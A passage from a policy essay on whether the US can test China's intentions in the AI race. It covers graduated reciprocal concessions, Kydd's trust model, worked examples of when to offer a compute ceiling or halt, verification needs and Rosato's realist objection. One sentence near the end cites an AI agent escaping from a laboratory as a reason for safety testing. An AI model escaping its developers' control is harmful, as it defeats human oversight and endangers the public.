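The evidence at the top of the table doesn't exist yet, because nobody has made China an offer it could respond to. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to produce such evidence, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a series of small concessions that its rival can verify and that don't leave the government defenceless. It carries out the first on schedule and invites the rival to respond. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes a larger step, and if the rival exploits the concession, the government stops or responds in proportion.

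President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. They had been negotiating for years, so the treaty can't be credited to Kennedy's announcement alone.

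Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* models mathematically how such steps build trust. In the model, each government is either trustworthy, meaning that it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, or untrustworthy, and neither knows which kind the other is. Kydd finds that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A useful step is therefore large enough that an untrustworthy government would rather not match it, but small enough that a trustworthy one can survive being cheated.

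For AI, the step might be a three-month ceiling on the size of new training runs, which the United States would extend only if China accepted the same limit. Whether it is worth offering depends on the chance *p* that China matches it:

offer if *p* > loss if unmatched ÷ (gain if matched + loss if unmatched)

Suppose the United States would gain 6 units from the ceiling if China matched it and lose 2 if China didn't. The ceiling would be worth offering if *p*, the probability that China would match the offer, were above 25%. With a full halt, the United States might gain 20 units if China matched it but lose 15 if China didn't, so *p* would have to be above 43%.

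In this invented example, China would match the ceiling 20% of the time if it were racing regardless, 70% if it were racing in response and 80% if it weren't racing. The hawk who starts by giving these three cases probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% expects a match 41% of the time, so he should support the ceiling. But he expects China to match a full halt only 24% of the time, based on the figures in the first table, so he should oppose a halt.

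| China has matched | Hawk's probability of "regardless" | Chance that China matches a full halt |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 60% | 24% |
| One step | 29% | 39% |
| Two steps | 10% | 48% |

After two matched steps, even the hawk should support offering a halt, provided the two steps are independent tests. A government that had found a way to fake the first step could also fake an identical second one, so each step has to require something new.

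Cooperation also reveals less when the reward for it is large. *Trust, Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models a government that reciprocates generously, and finds that this gives hostile governments a strong incentive to cooperate as well. Suppose Washington promised to lift its chip controls if China accepted the ceiling. A China racing regardless would want the chips, and might match the ceiling 60% of the time instead of 20%. The hawk would now expect a match 65% of the time, but seeing one would lower his estimate that China is racing regardless only from 60% to 55%. Washington would be more likely to get the limit, but would learn less from it about China's intentions.

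Kydd's model has some experimental support from a laboratory test by Yoder and Haynes (2020). They ran the test because scholars disagree about whether well-meaning states can escape mutual suspicion. Some think states must always assume the worst of each other, while others think they can find signals risky enough to be credible without being too dangerous to send. However, laboratory players risk small sums of money and know the rules of the game, while Chinese and American officials would be arguing about what counted as matching.

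All this depends on verification. Inspectors would need a list of large computing sites, a count of the chips in each and a way to tell a training run from the ordinary use of finished models. They would also have to look for sites that China hadn't declared.

Poor inspections would greatly weaken the test. In the first example, a China racing regardless had a 5% chance of passing a verified halt. If it could hide some of its work and pass 35% of the time, a pass would lower the hawk's estimate of the chance that China is racing regardless to only 50%, compared with 12.5% under strict inspection. The United States would have to accept inspectors too, since Beijing has no more reason to rely on promises than Washington does.

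### Rosato's doubt that anyone can know

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks that trying to infer a state's intentions can achieve very little. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He uses this to defend structural realism, the theory that great powers compete because no higher authority can protect them from one another. His policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* argues that since neither country can be confident that the other is peaceful, each builds up its forces and alliances, which alarms the other and leads it to do the same.

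In a later book, Rosato examines cases that other scholars treat as examples of trust, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that the governments still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage.

His argument applies well to AI, where most of the hardware has ordinary commercial uses and neither government can be sure the other's restraint would last. Chinese leaders can also change their minds after an analyst has read them correctly.

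Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen responded in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* Kydd's model suggests that governments can learn from costly acts without ever becoming certain. The hawk in the earlier example could change his policy without knowing China's intentions, as long as the chance that China would match a halt rose from 24% to above 43%. Haas and Owen have argued in other work that leaders form confident views of foreign governments, often because of shared or opposed ideologies. That describes leaders' behavior well, but it doesn't show that their views are correct.

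Rosato's cases also don't show that mistrust always produces a race. Britain may have mistrusted the United States in the early 1900s, but it withdrew much of its navy from the Western Hemisphere, where it could no longer afford to compete. China is another exception, since it kept its nuclear force small for decades. Great powers can decide that matching a rival they mistrust isn't worth the cost.

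If Rosato is right, his argument undermines confident hawks as much as confident doves. Someone who accepts that nobody can know China's intentions can't also claim to know that China would race no matter what the United States did. They can only say that the United States should prepare for that possibility, which leaves open how much to spend and what risks to accept.

### Choosing a policy without the answer

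Some American policies would be sensible under one hypothesis and harmful under another:

| US policy | Regardless | In response | Not racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash programme to build AGI | May preserve a lead | Intensifies the race | May start a race |
| A long halt without conditions | Gives up a lead | May end the race if China believes it | Risks little from the state, though Chinese companies may catch up |
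| Tighter chip controls | Slow a determined rival | Slow China but give it more reason to race | Cost sales and encourage Chinese chipmaking |

A crash programme needs the answer most, because it is expensive and hard to reverse. Suppose it would be worth 6 units if China were racing regardless, but would cost 8 if China were racing in response and 10 if it weren't racing. The hawk's expected gain is:

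0.6 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.2

So on these invented figures, even someone who thinks "regardless" is twice as likely as "in response" should be almost indifferent. A hawk who expects decisive benefits from reaching AGI first would replace the 6 with a much larger number. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in disaster for everyone would make even that number negative.

Chip controls depend less on the answer because Washington can adjust them, but they are still a gamble. Liu accepts that countries should insure themselves against a dangerous China, but warns that the insurance defeats its purpose if it helps produce the danger.

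Better protection against the theft of AI models makes sense under all three hypotheses. If China is racing, stolen models would help it catch up, and if it isn't, criminals and other governments might still want them. Protecting the models also gives Beijing little reason to speed up its own work. Testing American systems for dangerous behaviour has similar advantages, since an agent that escapes from an American laboratory is dangerous whatever China intends. Very long tests could reduce the United States' lead, so hawks and doves may still disagree about how long testing should take.

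The incident channel that the two governments have agreed to set up would also be useful in all three cases. Research into verification is also worth funding now, because engineers may need years to find a way to check a training run without exposing a company's secrets. Until they do, neither government can make the kind of offer that would test the other's intentions.
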